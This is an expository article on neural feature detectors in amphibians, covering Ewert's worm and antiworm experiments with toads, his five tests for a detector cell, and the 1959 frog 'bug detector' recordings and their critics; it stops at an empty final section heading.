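# The neural feature detectors behind animals' responses to sign stimuli

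## Sign stimuli, the amphibian visual pathway and the tests for a detector

The common toad, *Bufo bufo*, eats beetles, woodlice, worms and other small animals, which it finds by sight, mainly by their movement. A hungry toad will also hunt a small dark strip of cardboard that an experimenter moves past it in the direction of the strip's long axis. The toad turns towards the strip, approaches, fixates it with both eyes and snaps. When the same strip moves at right angles to its long axis, the toad usually sits still. Researchers call the strip a "worm" when it moves lengthwise and an "antiworm" when it moves broadside on.

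A toad that hunts a piece of cardboard cannot be responding to whatever makes a beetle worth eating. Something in its nervous system links a simple visual pattern to a sequence of hunting movements. In the early 1960s, Jörg-Peter Ewert, a zoologist who later led a laboratory at the University of Kassel, began studying which nerve cells make that link and what they respond to. In *The Neural Basis of Visually Guided Behavior*, Ewert (1974) described this work as a search for the chain of events between a key stimulus and a fixed pattern of responses. Other researchers have since studied the same question in zebrafish, mice and flies.

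### The terms

A **sign stimulus**, or key stimulus, is a simple feature or combination of features that is enough to release a particular behaviour when the animal is motivated. For the hunting toad, it is the relation between a moving object's length along its direction of travel and its length across it. Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, stresses that this relation defines a category rather than any one animal. Millipedes and beetles both fit because they are fairly narrow and move along the axis of the body. Motivation matters because the toad's threshold for hunting rises in the mating season, when a strip that triggered hunting in summer may have no effect.

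A **releasing mechanism** is whatever in the nervous system links recognition of a sign stimulus to the matching behaviour. In the toad, it must locate prey as well as recognise it, because the toad turns towards prey off to the side but snaps at prey close in front. *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* (1987), a long review of prey-catching in toads, treats these mechanisms as innate but partly open to change by experience. The term refers to a function, which might be performed by one cell, one class of cells or a large network.

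Neurons signal by firing brief electrical impulses, called spikes. A **feature detector** is a neuron, or class of neurons, whose firing is tuned to a particular pattern in the input. The best-known examples are the "bug detectors" in the frog's eye, which fire when a small dark object moves past. A neuron's **receptive field** is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus changes its firing. If a cell's receptive field is on the toad's left, even a very wormlike strip on the right has no effect on that cell.

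A **cue-keyed drive** is a tendency to pursue or avoid something, triggered by a perceptual cue whether or not the thing the cue usually indicates is present. The toad's pursuit of cardboard and its retreat from a large moving square of the same harmless material are both examples. An observer can establish a cue-keyed drive by watching how the animal responds to dummies, but showing that a feature detector lies behind it requires examining the brain.

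### From the eye to the muscles

Frogs and toads keep their eyes nearly still. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1968), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, a reprint of a 1959 paper, note that the frog hunts on land by vision but does not move its eyes to follow prey. Its eyes move only to compensate when its body tilts or the whole scene turns. When the animal sits still, the image of the background therefore stays still on the retina, and a walking insect is one of the few things that change.

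Photoreceptors at the back of the eye detect light and pass signals through intermediate cells to the retinal ganglion cells, the eye's output neurons. Physiologists sort the frog's ganglion cells into classes R1 to R4, and the toad studies deal with R2, R3 and R4. The classes differ partly in the size of their receptive fields. These span roughly 4 to 6 degrees of visual angle for R2, 8 to 10 for R3 and 12 to 16 for R4. An object 2.5 millimetres wide covers about 2 degrees when it is 7 centimetres from the eye, so an R2 field at that distance is about 5 to 7 millimetres across.

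The axons of the ganglion cells, the long fibres that carry their spikes, form the optic nerve. Almost all of them cross to the opposite side of the brain, where they supply two regions in parallel. The larger is the **optic tectum**, the main visual centre of the midbrain. It is laid out as a map, with neighbouring points in the tectum corresponding to neighbouring points in the visual field. The **pretectum**, which Ewert calls the pretectal thalamus, lies just in front of the tectum and also receives a map of the visual field.

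The tectum and pretectum respond differently to the same input. The tectum contains cells that respond well to small moving objects, and its activity promotes hunting. Many pretectal cells respond best to large objects, or to objects that extend across their direction of movement, and activity in the pretectum promotes ducking and escape. The pretectum also sends inhibitory axons to the tectum on the same side, so tectal cells fire less when the pretectum responds strongly. A tectal cell's response to a cardboard strip therefore depends on both excitation from the eye and inhibition from the pretectum.

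Axons from the tectum descend to the medulla oblongata, the part of the hindbrain that contains the motor centres for the head. Some run towards the groups of motor neurons that control the jaw and tongue muscles used in snapping. Forebrain regions influence this short route from eye to tongue without being part of it. The striatum affects whether the toad attends to prey at all, and part of the pallium, which corresponds to the mammalian hippocampus, takes part in learning.

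### Sensitive, selective and specific tuning

Neurons all along this pathway respond to a moving strip of cardboard. Most of them also respond to many other stimuli, so we need to specify how closely a cell's tuning matches the sign stimulus. Ewert, Borchers and Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, sorted cells into three grades. They did not formally define the grades, but they used the terms consistently.

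A *sensitive* neuron changes its firing when the feature changes. Class T5.1 in the tectum is sensitive to length along the direction of movement, and class TH3 in the pretectum to extension across it. A *selective* neuron responds more strongly to some configurations than to others in a way that matches the animal's behaviour, firing more as the worm grows longer and less as the antiworm does. T5.2 in the tectum was the only selective class in the study. A *specific* neuron would respond to only one configuration, but no neuron in the study did.

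To compare cells with behaviour, Ewert and colleagues started from a small square and lengthened one side in steps, up to ten times, either along the movement or across it. They counted how often 20 toads turned towards each shape, and set those counts beside the firing rates of six classes of neuron. For a worm and an antiworm of equal size they calculated a contrast value:

D = (R_W − R_A) / (R_W + R_A)

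R_W is the average response to the worm and R_A the average response to the antiworm. If a cell fires 30 spikes a second to the worm and 10 to the antiworm, D is 20/40, or 0.5. If the cell is silent to the antiworm, D is 1, which amounts to a yes-or-no distinction between the two. Even a D of 1 would not show that the cell is specific to the worm, because it might also fire to squares or to many untested stimuli.

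They also correlated each class's response curve with the toads' own. Every class scored 0.9 on the worm series, so only the antiworm series separated them, with scores ranging from 0.2 for TH3 to 0.8 for the retina's R2 cells and 0.9 for T5.2. The contrast value is also needed to distinguish "sensitive" R2 cells from "selective" T5.2 cells, because a correlation coefficient measures only whether two curves rise and fall together, not by how much. A cell whose firing barely dips for the antiworm can score as well as one that almost stops. On these measures, selectivity is a matter of degree, and it holds only for the stimuli that the experimenter chose to compare.

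Ewert avoids calling T5.2 cells "worm detectors" because they respond preferentially, but not exclusively, to wormlike objects. He prefers "prey detector" because the cell's output measures how likely a stimulus is to fit the category of things the toad hunts. The term is reasonable if it isn't taken to mean that the cell fires only for prey.

### Ewert's five questions

Good tuning does not show that a cell has anything to do with hunting. Three relations between a neuron and a behaviour are easy to run together here. The two *correlate* if they vary together. The neuron's activity is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it. It is *sufficient* if producing the activity, with no prey present, produces the behaviour. Ewert asks which neurons and which firing patterns are necessary or sufficient for recognising a sign stimulus and starting the response, and he breaks the problem into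 five questions about a candidate cell:

1. Does it respond best to the sign stimulus that releases the behaviour?
2. Does its firing go with the behaviour in an animal that is free to move?
3. Does its firing change when the animal is not ready to respond?
4. Does electrical stimulation of the place where such cells lie release the behaviour?
5. If an experimenter alters the cell's tuning, does the behaviour alter in the same way?

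Recording from a cell shows which stimulus it responds to most strongly. The experimenter lowers a fine electrode into the brain of an immobilised toad, moves shapes across the cell's receptive field and compares the cell's response curve with one from behavioural tests. A good match is a correlation between two sets of measurements, usually from different animals. It is consistent with the cell driving hunting, but equally consistent with the cell merely receiving a copy of a signal that drives hunting through other cells.

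Recording from a toad that can walk and snap is harder because the electrode has to move with the animal, but it can show whether a cell fires before or after the toad moves, which recording from a paralysed toad cannot. If the cell's firing increases before the toad starts to turn, the turn did not cause the firing. The firing may not have caused the turn either, because another group of cells could excite the candidate cell a moment before exciting the motor centres. Free movement can also change the cells' tuning. Ewert reports that tectal cells in immobilised toads respond according to the visual angle an object covers, while in moving toads they respond according to its real size, as the hunting toad does.

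To test whether a cell's firing depends on the toad's readiness to hunt, the experimenter shows the toad the same strip when it is hunting and when it is inattentive, so that the eye receives the same image both times. A cell that fires less when the toad ignores the strip is more closely linked to the decision to hunt than one that fires equally both times, whose response depends on the strip regardless of what the toad is about to do. However, inattention may depress activity across much of the brain, in which case a drop in one cell's firing is little evidence of that cell's particular role.

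Stimulation is the only one of the five tests that bears directly on sufficiency. A weak current through an electrode in the tectal layer that contains the prey-selective cells makes a toad turn or snap as if prey were present at the place in the visual field that corresponds to that point on the tectal map. But the current excites every class of neuron near the electrode tip, and probably fibres that are only passing through. The experiment therefore shows that activity at the site is enough to produce the response, but it cannot show whether activity in the T5.2 cells alone would be.

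Altering a cell's tuning is the most stringent test on the list. The pretectum inhibits the tectum, so an experimenter can destroy the pretectum and observe both a T5.2 cell and the toad's behaviour. In Ewert's toads, after the lesion, the cell fired strongly at the antiworm and the toad hunted it. The cell and the behaviour changed together after an intervention, which is much harder to attribute to coincidence than a match between two curves. But the lesion removes inhibition from many tectal cells, so the behaviour may have changed because of T5.2, its neighbours, or both.

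A lesion that abolishes a behaviour may have removed recognition of the stimulus, or only a condition that recognition needs. A toad with a damaged striatum ignores prey, so by this test the striatum is necessary for hunting. Stimulating it makes an inattentive toad respond to prey already in view but releases no hunting when there is no prey, so its activity is not sufficient. Neither result shows that the striatum detects prey. Ewert thinks it controls attention by lifting the pretectum's inhibition of the tectum.

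Ewert answers yes to all five questions for T5.2. He concludes that streams of visual information converge on feature-selective cells, and he prefers this account to one in which recognition exists only as a pattern spread across huge numbers of neurons. The five answers count against this extreme form of the distributed view, because the firing of a single class of cell distinguishes worm from antiworm. They are less decisive against milder forms, because Ewert supposes that several classes of tectal cell act in combination to release each movement, that small populations of cells within a class function together, and that one prey-selective neuron is probably not enough to make a toad strike.

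The five questions do not include a test of what happens when only the candidate cells stop firing. Removing the whole tectum abolishes the toad's turning towards prey, but it removes every other class of tectal neuron along with T5.2. Neither surgery nor electric current can target one class without affecting its neighbours, so the claim that the T5.2 cells themselves are necessary remained an inference.

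## Recordings from the frog's optic nerve: the "bug detectors"

The search for cells that pick out prey began in the frog's eye. An electrode in the optic nerve can record the spikes of a single fibre, showing what one ganglion cell responds to. The fibres seemed to signal brightening and dimming when experimenters used spots of light, but some seemed to signal insects when the stimuli were small, dark, moving objects.

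### Spots of light

In the 1930s, the American physiologist Haldan Keffer Hartline recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve while switching small spots of light on and off. He found three types of fibre, which Kuffler (1953) later summarised. ON fibres fire for as long as the light stays on, OFF fibres fire when it goes out, and ON-OFF fibres fire briefly each time the light goes on or off.

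Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, then asked how different parts of one receptive field work together. Barlow (1953) found in *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina* that OFF fibres add up the dimming across the whole field, giving less weight to the edge than to the centre. In ON-OFF fibres, a light coming on at the centre triggers several spikes, but a second light at the far edge of the field greatly reduces that response. The same happens when both lights go off. Because of this antagonism between centre and surround, an ON-OFF fibre measures how unevenly light falls on its field. Barlow also found that these fibres were extremely sensitive to movement. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a review of research on the retina's amacrine cells, attributes the suppression mainly to those cells and to horizontal cells, both of which carry signals sideways across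 the retina.

Barlow linked the ON-OFF fibres to feeding. A small moving object makes a frog turn, hop closer and snap, and the same kind of object makes an ON-OFF fibre fire vigorously. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he later described this as a proposal that the ON-OFF units detect "snapworthy objects". He thought some sensory cells might pick out "passwords", his word for sign stimuli, but he did not expect such a cell to decide what the animal does. His example was scratching. The decision to scratch depends on the state of the whole animal, but a cell low in the nervous system could still sort touches into those worth scratching and those not. On this view, a cell in the eye could sort moving objects without information about whether the frog was hungry.

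### The 1959 experiment

Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that results from spots of light could be misleading, because a spot has a size, an outline, a curvature and a contrast with its background as well as a brightness, and a fibre that fires when the spot appears might be responding to any of these. They decided to show the frog as many kinds of stimulus as they could and look for what the effective ones had in common.

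Lettvin and colleagues used *Rana pipiens*, the northern leopard frog. They opened a small flap of bone behind the eye to reach the optic nerve, or over the brain to reach the tectum, and held the frog stretched out on a cork platform under a moist cloth. A frog in that position stays still. In front of the eye they placed an aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across and matt grey on the inside. Small magnets held the test objects against the inner surface, and the experimenter moved the objects by sliding a large magnet over the outside by hand. The eye sat at the centre, 7 inches from the surface, so one degree of visual angle covered about 3 millimetres.

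Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues did not try to plot response curves. In their 1961 follow-up, *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, they explain that they judged responses by listening to the spikes, and took records only to illustrate their papers. They had found early on that recording everything led them to standardise their methods too soon. They wanted to know which events produced the strongest and weakest responses, and which aspects of an image they could change without affecting the response. This was a good way to search a large space of stimuli, but nobody can calculate a contrast value from their results, or compare a response curve for the fibres with one for the frog's behaviour.

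Almost every fibre fell into one of four groups, and Lettvin and his colleagues described each group as performing a separate operation on the image. The receptive fields they reported in 1961 differ somewhat from those of 1959.

| Operation | What makes the fibre fire | Field in 1959 | Field in 1961 | Layer in the tectum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | A sharp edge, moving or still | About 2° | 2–4° | First (shallowest) |
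| Net convexity | A small dark object, or the corner of a larger one, that moves or has just moved | About 7° in one example | 3–5° | Second |
| Moving edge | Any distinct edge while it moves | About 12° | 7–11° | Third |
| Net dimming | A fall in light, above all at the centre | About 15° | About 15° | Fourth (deepest) |

The contrast fibres respond to edges of any shape that are lighter or darker than the background, and keep firing after the edge stops moving. Some keep firing at a low rate for at least a minute after the experimenter turns off the light, if an edge was in the field beforehand. Moving-edge fibres fire faster as the edge speeds up, within limits, and stop firing when it stops. They respond separately to the front and back edges of an object wider than about 5 degrees. Dimming fibres respond to a sudden drop in light with long, regular trains of spikes, and respond more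 strongly to larger and darker objects. The few remaining fibres fire faster the darker it is over a wide area.

Three of the four groups were already familiar. The contrast fibres are Hartline's ON fibres, since a small, well-focused spot of light has a sharp edge. The moving-edge fibres are his ON-OFF fibres, and the dimming fibres are his OFF fibres. Only the convexity fibres were new. Lettvin and colleagues thought earlier workers had missed these fibres because they do not respond to the spots of light everyone had been using. Barlow and the MIT group had each proposed a fibre suited to detecting food, but Barlow chose the ON-OFF fibres (the moving-edge detectors of the 1959 scheme), while the MIT group chose the convexity fibres, which Barlow had not seen.

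The fibres' anatomy also supports the grouping, which the experimenters made partly by ear. The first two groups have thin axons without myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up conduction, and together they make up about 97 per cent of the nerve. The other two have myelin and conduct at least several times faster. The fibres are thoroughly mixed in the nerve, but in the tectum each group ends in its own layer. Each layer holds a complete map of the retina, and the four maps line up, so an electrode pushed straight down meets fibres from all four groups that respond to roughly the same part of the visual field. The team also cut one optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months for it to grow back. The fibres returned to their proper places on the map and to their proper layers. This would be hard to explain if the four groups were only convenient divisions of a continuum, although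 Lettvin and colleagues did find some fibres that fell between the contrast and convexity groups.

### What makes a convexity detector fire

The convexity fibres underwent the most varied tests. Turning the room lights up or down had no effect on them. A dark object up to 3 degrees across (about 9 millimetres on the hemisphere) made a fibre fire as it passed through the receptive field, and the firing ended when the object left. If the object entered the field and stopped there, the fibre kept firing for a long time.

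To test the effect of shape, the experimenters moved a dark square, 8 degrees on a side, through the field of a fibre, which was about 7 degrees wide. The fibre did not respond at all when a flat side led, but responded well when a corner did. Because the square is wider than the field, the only boundary inside the field when it enters side-first is a straight edge, whereas a corner is a sharp bulge of dark into light. Responses grew stronger as the outline became more curved, until the object was about half as wide as the field. Objects under about 1 degree had less effect as they crossed the field, but a fibre could still give a sustained response to one that entered and stopped. The smallest effective objects measured less than three minutes of arc, or about a sixth of a millimetre on the hemisphere.

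The fibre also fired more when the object moved jerkily than when it moved smoothly, provided that the jerks came more than half a second apart. Even a displacement that the experimenter could barely see raised the firing rate, which then slowly died down. In 1961 the team added that the object had to move towards the centre of the field. If the object had travelled the same path a few seconds earlier, the fibre might not continue firing when the object stopped.

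The experimenters could also cut the sustained response short. While the fibre was firing in response to a motionless object, they darkened the scene for a tenth of a second, the shortest interval they tried. When the light came back, the object was still in place, but the fibre stayed silent until the object moved again, however slightly. The team called this erasure. It shows that the fibre's firing depends on whether the object has moved and has stayed in view since, not simply on whether a dark, rounded object is in the field.

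In several tests, an object moved either with its background or separately from it. A chequered or dotted pattern that moved as a whole produced little or no response, but if one dot moved separately from the rest, the fibre responded to it as though it were alone. The best-known version used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's height. When the experimenters waved the photograph about 7 inches from the eye, the fibre did not fire. When they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object, 1 degree across, over the part of the picture inside the receptive field, the fibre responded strongly. It stopped responding when they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together. A frog's own movement shifts the whole image across its retina, so in grass a fibre of this kind would fire only when something moved separately from the background.

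Contrast mattered little as long as a dark object was distinguishable from the background and had a crisp edge. A disc with a very dark centre that faded gradually into the surrounding grey was much less effective than an evenly grey disc only slightly darker than the background. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect unless they stood out far enough from it to cast a shadow at the edge.

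### A measurement and a name

At the end of the 1959 paper, Lettvin and colleagues wrote, "We have been tempted, for example, to call the convexity detectors 'bug perceivers.'" They went over the fibre's main properties again and all but endorsed the name by asking, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?"

The team named each type of fibre after the quality that excited it most, which in this case gives "convexity detector", a more modest name than "bug detector". They varied the convexity, size, darkness, sharpness and movement of the stimuli, which the 1961 paper describes as paper silhouettes. Neither paper compares an insect with an inedible object of the same outline and movement. By 1961 the team had settled on a longer name for the same fibres, "movement-gated, dark convex boundary detectors", in which every word corresponds to a test.

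The 1959 study did not measure feeding behaviour. The frogs were stretched out on cork and did not hunt, and the introduction gives no data for its remark that frogs leap at any insect-sized thing that moves like an insect. The experimenters did not remove ganglion cells to see whether the frog would stop hunting, or stimulate them to see whether it would snap when no prey was present. When they cut the optic nerve, they tested the map that grew back but not feeding. The paper addresses only half of the first of Ewert's five questions about a candidate cell, because the experimenters found the best stimulus for the cell but did not measure the best stimulus for the behaviour.

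Some of the results do not fit the name "bug detector" well. A single fibre responded well to the leading corner of a square about 25 millimetres wide at that distance, several times the size of the fly-sized object in the photograph test. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, argues that the hard part of recognising a pattern is avoiding false responses to things that share some of its features. The corner of a large square shares darkness, curvature and movement with a fly, and the convexity fibre fires at it. The frog might still tell the two apart by comparing many fibres, but then detection would depend on that comparison rather than on any single fibre. The sustained response also fits the name poorly. The team reports that a frog will starve among motionless insects, yet a convexity fibre can go on firing at an object that has stopped. The frog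 does remember a moving thing for a while if it stays in view, so the firing may serve that memory, but it cannot by itself trigger a snap.

Guesses about a cell's function are still useful for choosing stimuli. Barlow compares sensory physiology to studying a bird's wing without knowing that birds fly. The investigator can describe the feathers and muscles but will probably miss what matters. The MIT group found the convexity fibres because they thought about what a frog needs to see, and so tried small moving objects as well as flashes. But naming a cell after its guessed function is a problem, because everyone who uses the name repeats an untested claim about behaviour.

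The physiologists best placed to judge the work were slow to accept it. Barlow recalls that Hartline told him of the claims when they first appeared, and that neither of them believed much of what they heard. Hartline was particularly surprised that some ganglion cells responded to movement in one direction and not the other. Barlow then remembered that a few years earlier he had looked for directional responses in the frog, to test an idea about the eye movements that follow a turning scene. He had found some cells with a preferred direction, but it was usually the wrong one for his idea, and he had dropped the matter. He became convinced only when he and R. M. Hill found such cells in the rabbit. Recordings from the rabbit also supported the MIT group's claim that the response to a pattern can stay much the same over a wide range of light levels. These results support the general view that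 ganglion cells respond to patterns and not just to brightness, but they do not concern the convexity fibres or show whether those fibres detect bugs.

Near the end of *Retinal ganglion cells responding selectively to direction and speed of image*, Barlow, Hill and Levick (1964) say that their discussion agrees closely with the MIT group's ideas, "but we do not feel happy with the names they give their units." The complaint is a narrow one. They accepted most of the science, and one of them had himself suggested that cells in the retina detect things worth snapping at. Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) nevertheless cited the remark as an example of scientific quarrelling.

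Barlow and Levick (1965) used a plainer term, "directionally selective", for a cell that fires vigorously when an object moves one way through its receptive field and little or not at all when the object moves back. Researchers can test whether a cell meets this definition by recording from it, and the term still applies whatever the animal turns out to use the cell for. Barlow's later term, "trigger feature", likewise refers to the pattern that makes a cell fire, without specifying what the pattern means to the animal. He added that the rate of firing might show how certain it is that the feature is present. Such a cell could help a frog hunt even if it also responded to things other than prey.

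Most people now use the catchier name "bug detector" instead of "bug perceiver", and the original hedge has tended to disappear. The University of Edinburgh's *Inf1 CG, VMA lecture 3* says that the researchers went so far as to acknowledge that the cells seem to be specialised as "bug detectors". Under the heading "Bug Detectors", NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes* combine the "bug perceivers" remark from the conclusion with the photograph test from the results, so a student could easily mistake the name for a finding.

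### Matching the fibres to classes R1 to R4

The classes R1 to R4 seem to correspond to the four operations in order, and their receptive fields support this match. R1 fields are 2 to 3 degrees across, close to those of the contrast fibres, and R2 fields overlap the range that the MIT group gave in 1961 for the convexity fibres. R3 and R4 likewise fit the moving-edge and dimming fibres. R3 cells respond strongly to changes in contrast, as the moving-edge fibres do, and R4 cells depend on dimming.

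The MIT group's account and Ewert's later summary disagree about erasure. The MIT group found that a brief darkness permanently ended the response of the convexity fibres, whereas the contrast fibres started firing again when the light returned. This is one of the main differences between the two fibre types in both the 1959 and 1961 papers. Ewert's summary reverses it, giving R1 cells sustained responses that darkness can erase and saying that R2 cells lack this property. The simplest explanation is that the two entries were swapped somewhere between the original experiments and the summary. A real difference between species is also possible, since the summary covers frogs and toads together, and Lettvin and colleagues warn that their findings apply only to the frog and not "even in other amphibia". The intermediate fibres may have added to the confusion, because some convexity fibres were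 not completely erasable. "R2" and "convexity detector" are still reasonable counterparts, given their field size and response to small objects, but erasure should not be used to tell R1 from R2 without checking which account an author follows.

The German neurophysiologists Otto-Joachim Grüsser and Ursula Grüsser-Cornehls tested the classes of retinal ganglion cell quantitatively, which the MIT group had chosen not to do. They concluded that no class in frogs or toads qualifies as a detector specific to prey. They did not conclude that the retina's output is irrelevant to hunting, since each class still gives the brain information that matters for perception.

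R1, R2 and R3 cells respond best to an object as wide as their receptive field, and R4 cells to one wider than 16 degrees. An object that just fills the centre of the field excites the cell most, while a larger one also covers the surround, which suppresses the response. Antagonism of the kind Barlow described in 1953 therefore gives a cell a preferred size without any mechanism for recognising prey. This preference is for visual angle, not real size. A 3-millimetre fly at 7 inches covers the same angle as a 30-millimetre animal at 70 inches, and R cells, unlike tectal cells, still respond to angular size in a toad that is free to move. Physiologists have since found ganglion cells tuned to small objects in mice and zebrafish, where the same caution about names applies.

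If no single class of ganglion cell identifies prey, the brain has to combine their outputs. Soon after the 1959 paper, Maturana himself proposed that categories of object depend on combinations of ganglion cell responses and on further processing. The layout of the tectum would allow this, because a tectal cell with a dendrite that reaches up through all four layers could combine the results of all four operations at one place in the visual field.

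Below the layers of optic fibres, the MIT group found cells with quite different properties. They examined well over a hundred and described two extreme types. "Newness" neurons had receptive fields about 30 degrees across and responded to a moving object, but hardly at all if it repeated the same path within 5 to 10 seconds. "Sameness" neurons covered nearly the whole visual field and responded best to objects about 3 degrees across. Once a small object had set such a cell firing, the cell gave a burst of spikes at every jerk or turn, wherever the object went, and fired slowly in between. When two objects moved at once, some sameness neurons signalled the turns of only one. If the experimenter stopped that object, the cell took several seconds to start signalling the turns of the other. Lettvin and colleagues called these descriptions provisional and said they could hardly describe such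 cells without words usually kept for the behaviour of animals.

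## Behavioural tests with moving stripes: worm and antiworm

Lettvin and colleagues identified which objects excite nerve fibres in the frog's eye, but they did not measure which objects a frog hunts. Ewert's group measured this in the common toad. Their basic test requires only a hungry toad, black cardboard and a motor.

### Counting turns

The toad sits in a small glass cylinder while a motor moves a cardboard dummy around it in a horizontal circle, at constant speed and against a plain white background. A toad that takes the dummy for prey turns its head and body until the dummy is in front of both eyes. The dummy keeps moving, so the toad soon has to turn again. The experimenter counts the turns in a fixed period, such as a minute.

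Ewert argues that turning, the first step in catching prey, depends on a dummy's shape in the same way as snapping does. This suggests that the toad has already sorted prey from non-prey when it starts to turn. He was replying to Otto-Joachim Grüsser and Ursula Grüsser-Cornehls, who held that a frog does not recognise what it sees before it reacts. The turn also brings the object into view of both eyes, but recognition does not depend on this, because toads with only one working eye still recognise prey.

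If the toad follows the dummy all the way round, its turns must add up to the distance the dummy travels:

turns per minute × average angle of a turn = degrees the dummy travels per minute

In the 1978 study by Ewert and colleagues, the dummy moved at 20 degrees a second, or 1,200 degrees a minute. A toad that follows it in turns of 40 degrees therefore makes 30 turns a minute, or 20 if it lets the dummy get 60 degrees ahead before each turn.

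This equation follows from geometry alone and would hold for anything the toad followed. To treat the count as a measure of "prey value", we must also assume that a toad turns sooner, and gives up less often, when an object looks more like prey. That assumption is plausible, but it only allows the counts to rank dummies. A dummy that draws 30 turns a minute need not be twice as preylike as one that draws 15. Once a toad stops following the dummy, the equation no longer applies and the count is just how often the toad responds. Ewert and colleagues also treat the count as an index of the probability that a dummy fits the toad's category of prey. This is best read as a definition, because they have no separate measure of that probability to check it against.

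### Three ways to enlarge a square

Worms and antiworms grow from a small black square in one direction only. Ewert also used a series of square dummies of increasing size.

The 1978 study used only worms and antiworms. The starting square measured 2.5 millimetres on each side and passed 70 millimetres from the toad's eye. The experimenters multiplied one side by 1, 2, 4, 8 or 10 and kept the other at 2.5 millimetres, so the longest worm was 25 millimetres long and the tallest antiworm was 25 millimetres high. The behavioural results had first appeared in a 1972 paper by Ewert.

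Within limits, toads turn more often towards longer worms. Lengthening a worm makes the most difference when it is between about 3 and 6.5 millimetres long, and toads discriminate less well between worms that are shorter or longer than that. They turn less and less often towards an antiworm as it gets taller. Toads hunt black squares most when the squares are about 10 millimetres on a side. They respond less to smaller or larger ones, and very large squares make them duck or flee.

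Researchers disagreed about the shape of the antiworm curve. Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls wrote in a 1976 review that hunting peaked when a stimulus extended 8 degrees across its direction of movement. Ewert and colleagues answered that neither their behavioural data nor their recordings from the prey-selective T5.2 cells contained such a peak. The reviewers may have had the square series in mind, where hunting did peak at about 8 degrees, the angle covered by a 10-millimetre square at a distance of 70 millimetres. The difference matters because an antiworm curve that falls from the start suggests that added height reduces hunting even when the dummy is very small.

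In another test, toads hunted a worm dummy much less when the experimenter added an upright piece on top of it. The dummy was still as long as before, so the toads weren't responding only to length, and something about the added height reduced the response.

### The discrimination index

The contrast value D is the difference between the responses to worm and antiworm divided by their sum. It can be calculated from counts of turns as well as from firing rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hungry toad turns towards the worm 30 times a minute and towards the antiworm 6 times. D is then 24/36, or about 0.67. A less hungry toad that turns 5 times towards the worm and once towards the antiworm has the same D, 4/6. D therefore separates the toad's preference from its general readiness to hunt, which is useful when animals differ in appetite. D must be zero for the starting square, because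 a square has no long axis and so the worm and antiworm are the same object.

This makes D sensitive to single turns when counts are low. One extra turn towards the antiworm lowers the hungry toad's D from 0.67 to 0.62, but the other toad's to 0.43. D also doesn't show whether a high value comes from a strong response to the worm or a weak one to the antiworm, so it cannot replace the two curves.

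### Changing the direction, speed and distance

Toads treat a horizontal strip as a worm when it moves horizontally, and treat the same strip as an antiworm when it moves vertically without rotating. This is the most informative of the control experiments because only the direction of movement changes, so the toad must be relating the strip's long axis to its path.

In *Prey selection by Toads (Bufo bufo L.) in response to configurational stimuli*, Beck and Ewert (1979) extended the test to dummies that moved towards the toad or away from it. They found the same relation between shape and movement, and retreating dummies released more hunting than approaching ones.

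The relation between shape and response was much the same at all the speeds Ewert's group tested, from 5 to 20 degrees a second. Borchers, Burghagen and Ewert (1978), in *Key stimuli of prey for toads (Bufo bufo L.)*, found that toads distinguish worms from antiworms across the movement patterns they tried, not only when the stimulus moves smoothly. However, toads hunted a small square more when it moved in steps than when it moved smoothly at the corresponding speed, and they hunted it most at one to two steps a second.

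The preference also holds at different distances, at least over the range at which toads normally hunt. A hunting toad judges an object's real size, an ability known as size constancy. Without it, the toad would have trouble as it approached its prey, since a 10-millimetre beetle covers about 8 degrees at 70 millimetres but nearly 23 degrees at 25 millimetres. But size constancy cannot explain the preference for worms because, as Ewert and colleagues point out, a worm and the matching antiworm are equal in size.

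### White stripes and "head preference"

In 1978 Ewert and colleagues also wrote that toads prefer worms whether the dummies are black on white or white on black. Ewert later wrote that the curves keep their general form with reversed contrast, but that toads discriminate less sharply between white shapes and have particular trouble telling white antiworms from white squares. Poor visibility is an unlikely cause, because small white dummies on black release more hunting than black ones of the same size on white.

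Reversing the contrast has a more striking effect on where the toad aims. Burghagen and Ewert (1982), in *Question of "head preference" in response to worm-like dummies during prey-capture*, report that toads fixate and snap at the leading end of a black worm on a white background, which they call "head preference". When the worm is white on a black background, toads aim at the trailing end instead. Both preferences hold across different stripe lengths and backgrounds, though only within limits for the black stripe. Weaker contrast or dots within the stripe can disrupt head preference.

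Ewert explains both preferences by proposing that the toad aims at the edge where the scene changes from white to black. This is the front edge of a black stripe moving over a white background, and the rear edge of a white stripe moving over a black background. Aiming at the front edge is a good way to hit a moving animal, but a toad that aims at the rear edge of a white stripe usually snaps behind it and misses.

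"Head preference", like "bug detector", therefore describes the usual result rather than the cue. The toad needs no information about heads to snap at the front end of a cardboard strip. The white stripe also shows that a toad can recognise prey without aiming at it correctly. The toad still hunts the white worm, but the edge it uses for aiming is now at the wrong end.

### Young toads and other species

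Toad tadpoles eat plants and show no preference for worms over antiworms. According to Ewert, young toads have the preference after metamorphosis, when they move onto land, without needing any experience of catching prey. The preference then matures as they grow. Size constancy develops only some months after metamorphosis, which is further evidence that the preference doesn't depend on it.

These observations rule out the possibility that toads learn to prefer worms because worms turn out to be food. Earlier visual experience might still contribute, since tadpoles see things move before they ever hunt. Both training and brain lesions can abolish the preference.

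Ewert reports some form of the preference in every land-living frog and toad his group examined. His bibliography, *Original Papers on Toad Vision*, lists a 1979 comparison of common toads with midwife toads, fire-bellied toads and tree frogs. The preference is clearest in the common toad and weakest in water frogs. Ewert takes it to be an adaptation to life on land. The ranking fits this, but the species differ in many other ways that could also explain it. Because the preference varies between species, the leopard frogs in the MIT experiments may not share the common toad's curves, so comparing those frogs' nerve fibres with this toad's behaviour proves little.

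### Is the cue "worm shape"?

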